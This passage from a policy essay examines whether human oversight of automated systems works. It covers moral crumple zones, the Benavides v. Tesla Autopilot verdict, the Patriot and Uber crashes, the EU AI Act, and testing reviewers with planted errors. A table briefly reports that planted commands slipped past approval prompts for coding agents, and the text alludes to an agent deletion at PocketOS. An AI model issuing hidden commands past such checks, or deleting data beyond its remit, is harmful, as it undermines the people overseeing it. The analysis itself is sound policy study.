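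The second reply is that people can handle unusual cases that the designers did not foresee, which is true if they have information the software lacks. A caseworker who has met a family may know that a missed appointment was due to a hospital stay. A reviewer who sees only the software's score and the data behind it has no such advantage. Similarly, the analysts who reportedly worked from outdated records before the Minab strike could not have corrected them by studying the same records more carefully.

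The third reply is that oversight can work if people design it well and measure the result. Some evidence supports this. Doctors who worked with a chatbot designed for collaboration scored higher than doctors with conventional resources, and warnings about particular recommendations reduced the harm from flawed advice. The first part of Green's argument is therefore too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. But anyone who gives this reply largely concedes Green's practical point that an agency should have to produce the evidence first.

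### The moral crumple zone

Green's argument about blame builds on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's main examples were the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

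The 2003 Patriot shootdown is a good example. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director, but the Army itself had chosen the training and the confusing arrangement of modes and launchers. The Tempe crash is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber's failings were serious, but the operator had been watching television, and an attentive driver would have had time to react.

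Elish's idea is most useful for asking how much control the person really had. A person near a badly designed system may still be at fault, but punishing them leaves the same design in place for the next operator.

The AI Act could either help protect human overseers from blame or make them easier to blame. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, so an overseer accused of missing an error could point out that the employer provided neither. But the article also requires deployers to designate an overseer, and a company could easily single out that person for blame.

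### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, a jury divided the blame for a crash between an inattentive driver and the company that designed the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

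Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere. McGee had already settled with them, according to CBT News, which calls the result the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot accident. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which makes Tesla's bill:

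- Compensation: 0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million ($19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo)
- Punitive damages: $200 million
- Total: about $243 million

The jury considered McGee about twice as responsible as Tesla, but more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages for its own conduct. The jury neither let McGee take the blame for Tesla's conduct nor accepted that a poor system excuses a driver who isn't looking at the road.

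Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, and she refused in a decision published on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and says that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the appeal was still pending in August.

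Two business-friendly groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) also objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

The Chamber's objection deserves an answer, because a company needs to know in advance what the law requires. But if following industry practice were always a defence, no carmaker would have a legal reason to be the first to monitor its drivers properly. One solution is to judge a company by whether it had good evidence that drivers would pay attention, whichever features it chose. Tesla would have struggled to show such evidence for this crash, given that NHTSA later described its system for keeping drivers engaged as weak.

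The case also shows the limits of leaving the matter to juries. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and it gives other companies no standard for how much monitoring is enough. If the appeals court reverses it, carmakers could draw quite a different lesson.

### Requiring a person or requiring evidence

A law can require a person to be present or require evidence that the person's check works. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes one rule of each kind for American weapons. Under the first, Congress would guarantee operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. Under the second, AI systems would have to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract.

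The five-second rule is easy to enforce because software can record the time. But the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and still had no reason to doubt the computer. The certification rule could have helped more, since tests had already shown that Patriot confused aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. Several earlier cases show the same difference between the two rules.

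| Case | Was a person in place? | What evidence would have shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Yes, a trained operator | Video of operators would have revealed phone use |
| Patriot in 2003 | Yes, a certified crew | Exercises and tests had already revealed the identification faults |
| Approval prompts for coding agents | Yes, the user | Planted commands showed that testers blocked only 13.6% |
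| Autopilot in Key Largo | Yes, the driver | Data on drivers' attention could have shown how often they looked away |

All four arrangements would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to be involved. In the Patriot case, the Army had the test results and fielded the system anyway, so evidence isn't enough by itself. A regulator or commander must also be able to stop a deployment that fails.

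Collecting evidence of effective oversight is harder than checking that someone has been assigned to provide it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements such as staying aware of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that existing frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

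Performance is easier to test than awareness. Suppose that a regulator wants reviewers to catch more than 80% of an AI's wrong recommendations. The deployer could plant 100 errors among ordinary cases, in a copy of the system so that nobody gets hurt, and pass if the reviewers catch at least 87. If each error is an independent trial, the chances of passing are:

- Reviewers who really catch 80%: about 5%
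- Reviewers who really catch 90%: about 88%

A test of this size would separate the two groups fairly well. The regulator would also need to count the correct recommendations the reviewers rejected, because reviewers who reject everything would catch all 100 errors.

The test has weaknesses. A deployer could plant errors that are easy to spot, so someone independent should choose the errors. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual. The result may no longer hold after the provider updates the model, and repeated tests might be expensive for a small company. It therefore makes sense to demand such evidence mainly where human review is supposed to prevent serious harm.

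A company might also respond to a failed test by removing the reviewers. That could be reasonable if a fixed rule or a delay protects people better, as a delay before deletion would have at PocketOS. It would be a mistake if the reviewers also give people a way to challenge decisions, since a catch rate doesn't measure that.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. A regulator could read this as a demand for evidence that oversight works, or as a description of a screen with a stop button. The Commission already had to write guidelines on Article 14, and the amending law requires it to cover Article 26 as well. The postponement gives the Commission until December 2027 to explain what providers and deployers must be able to show.
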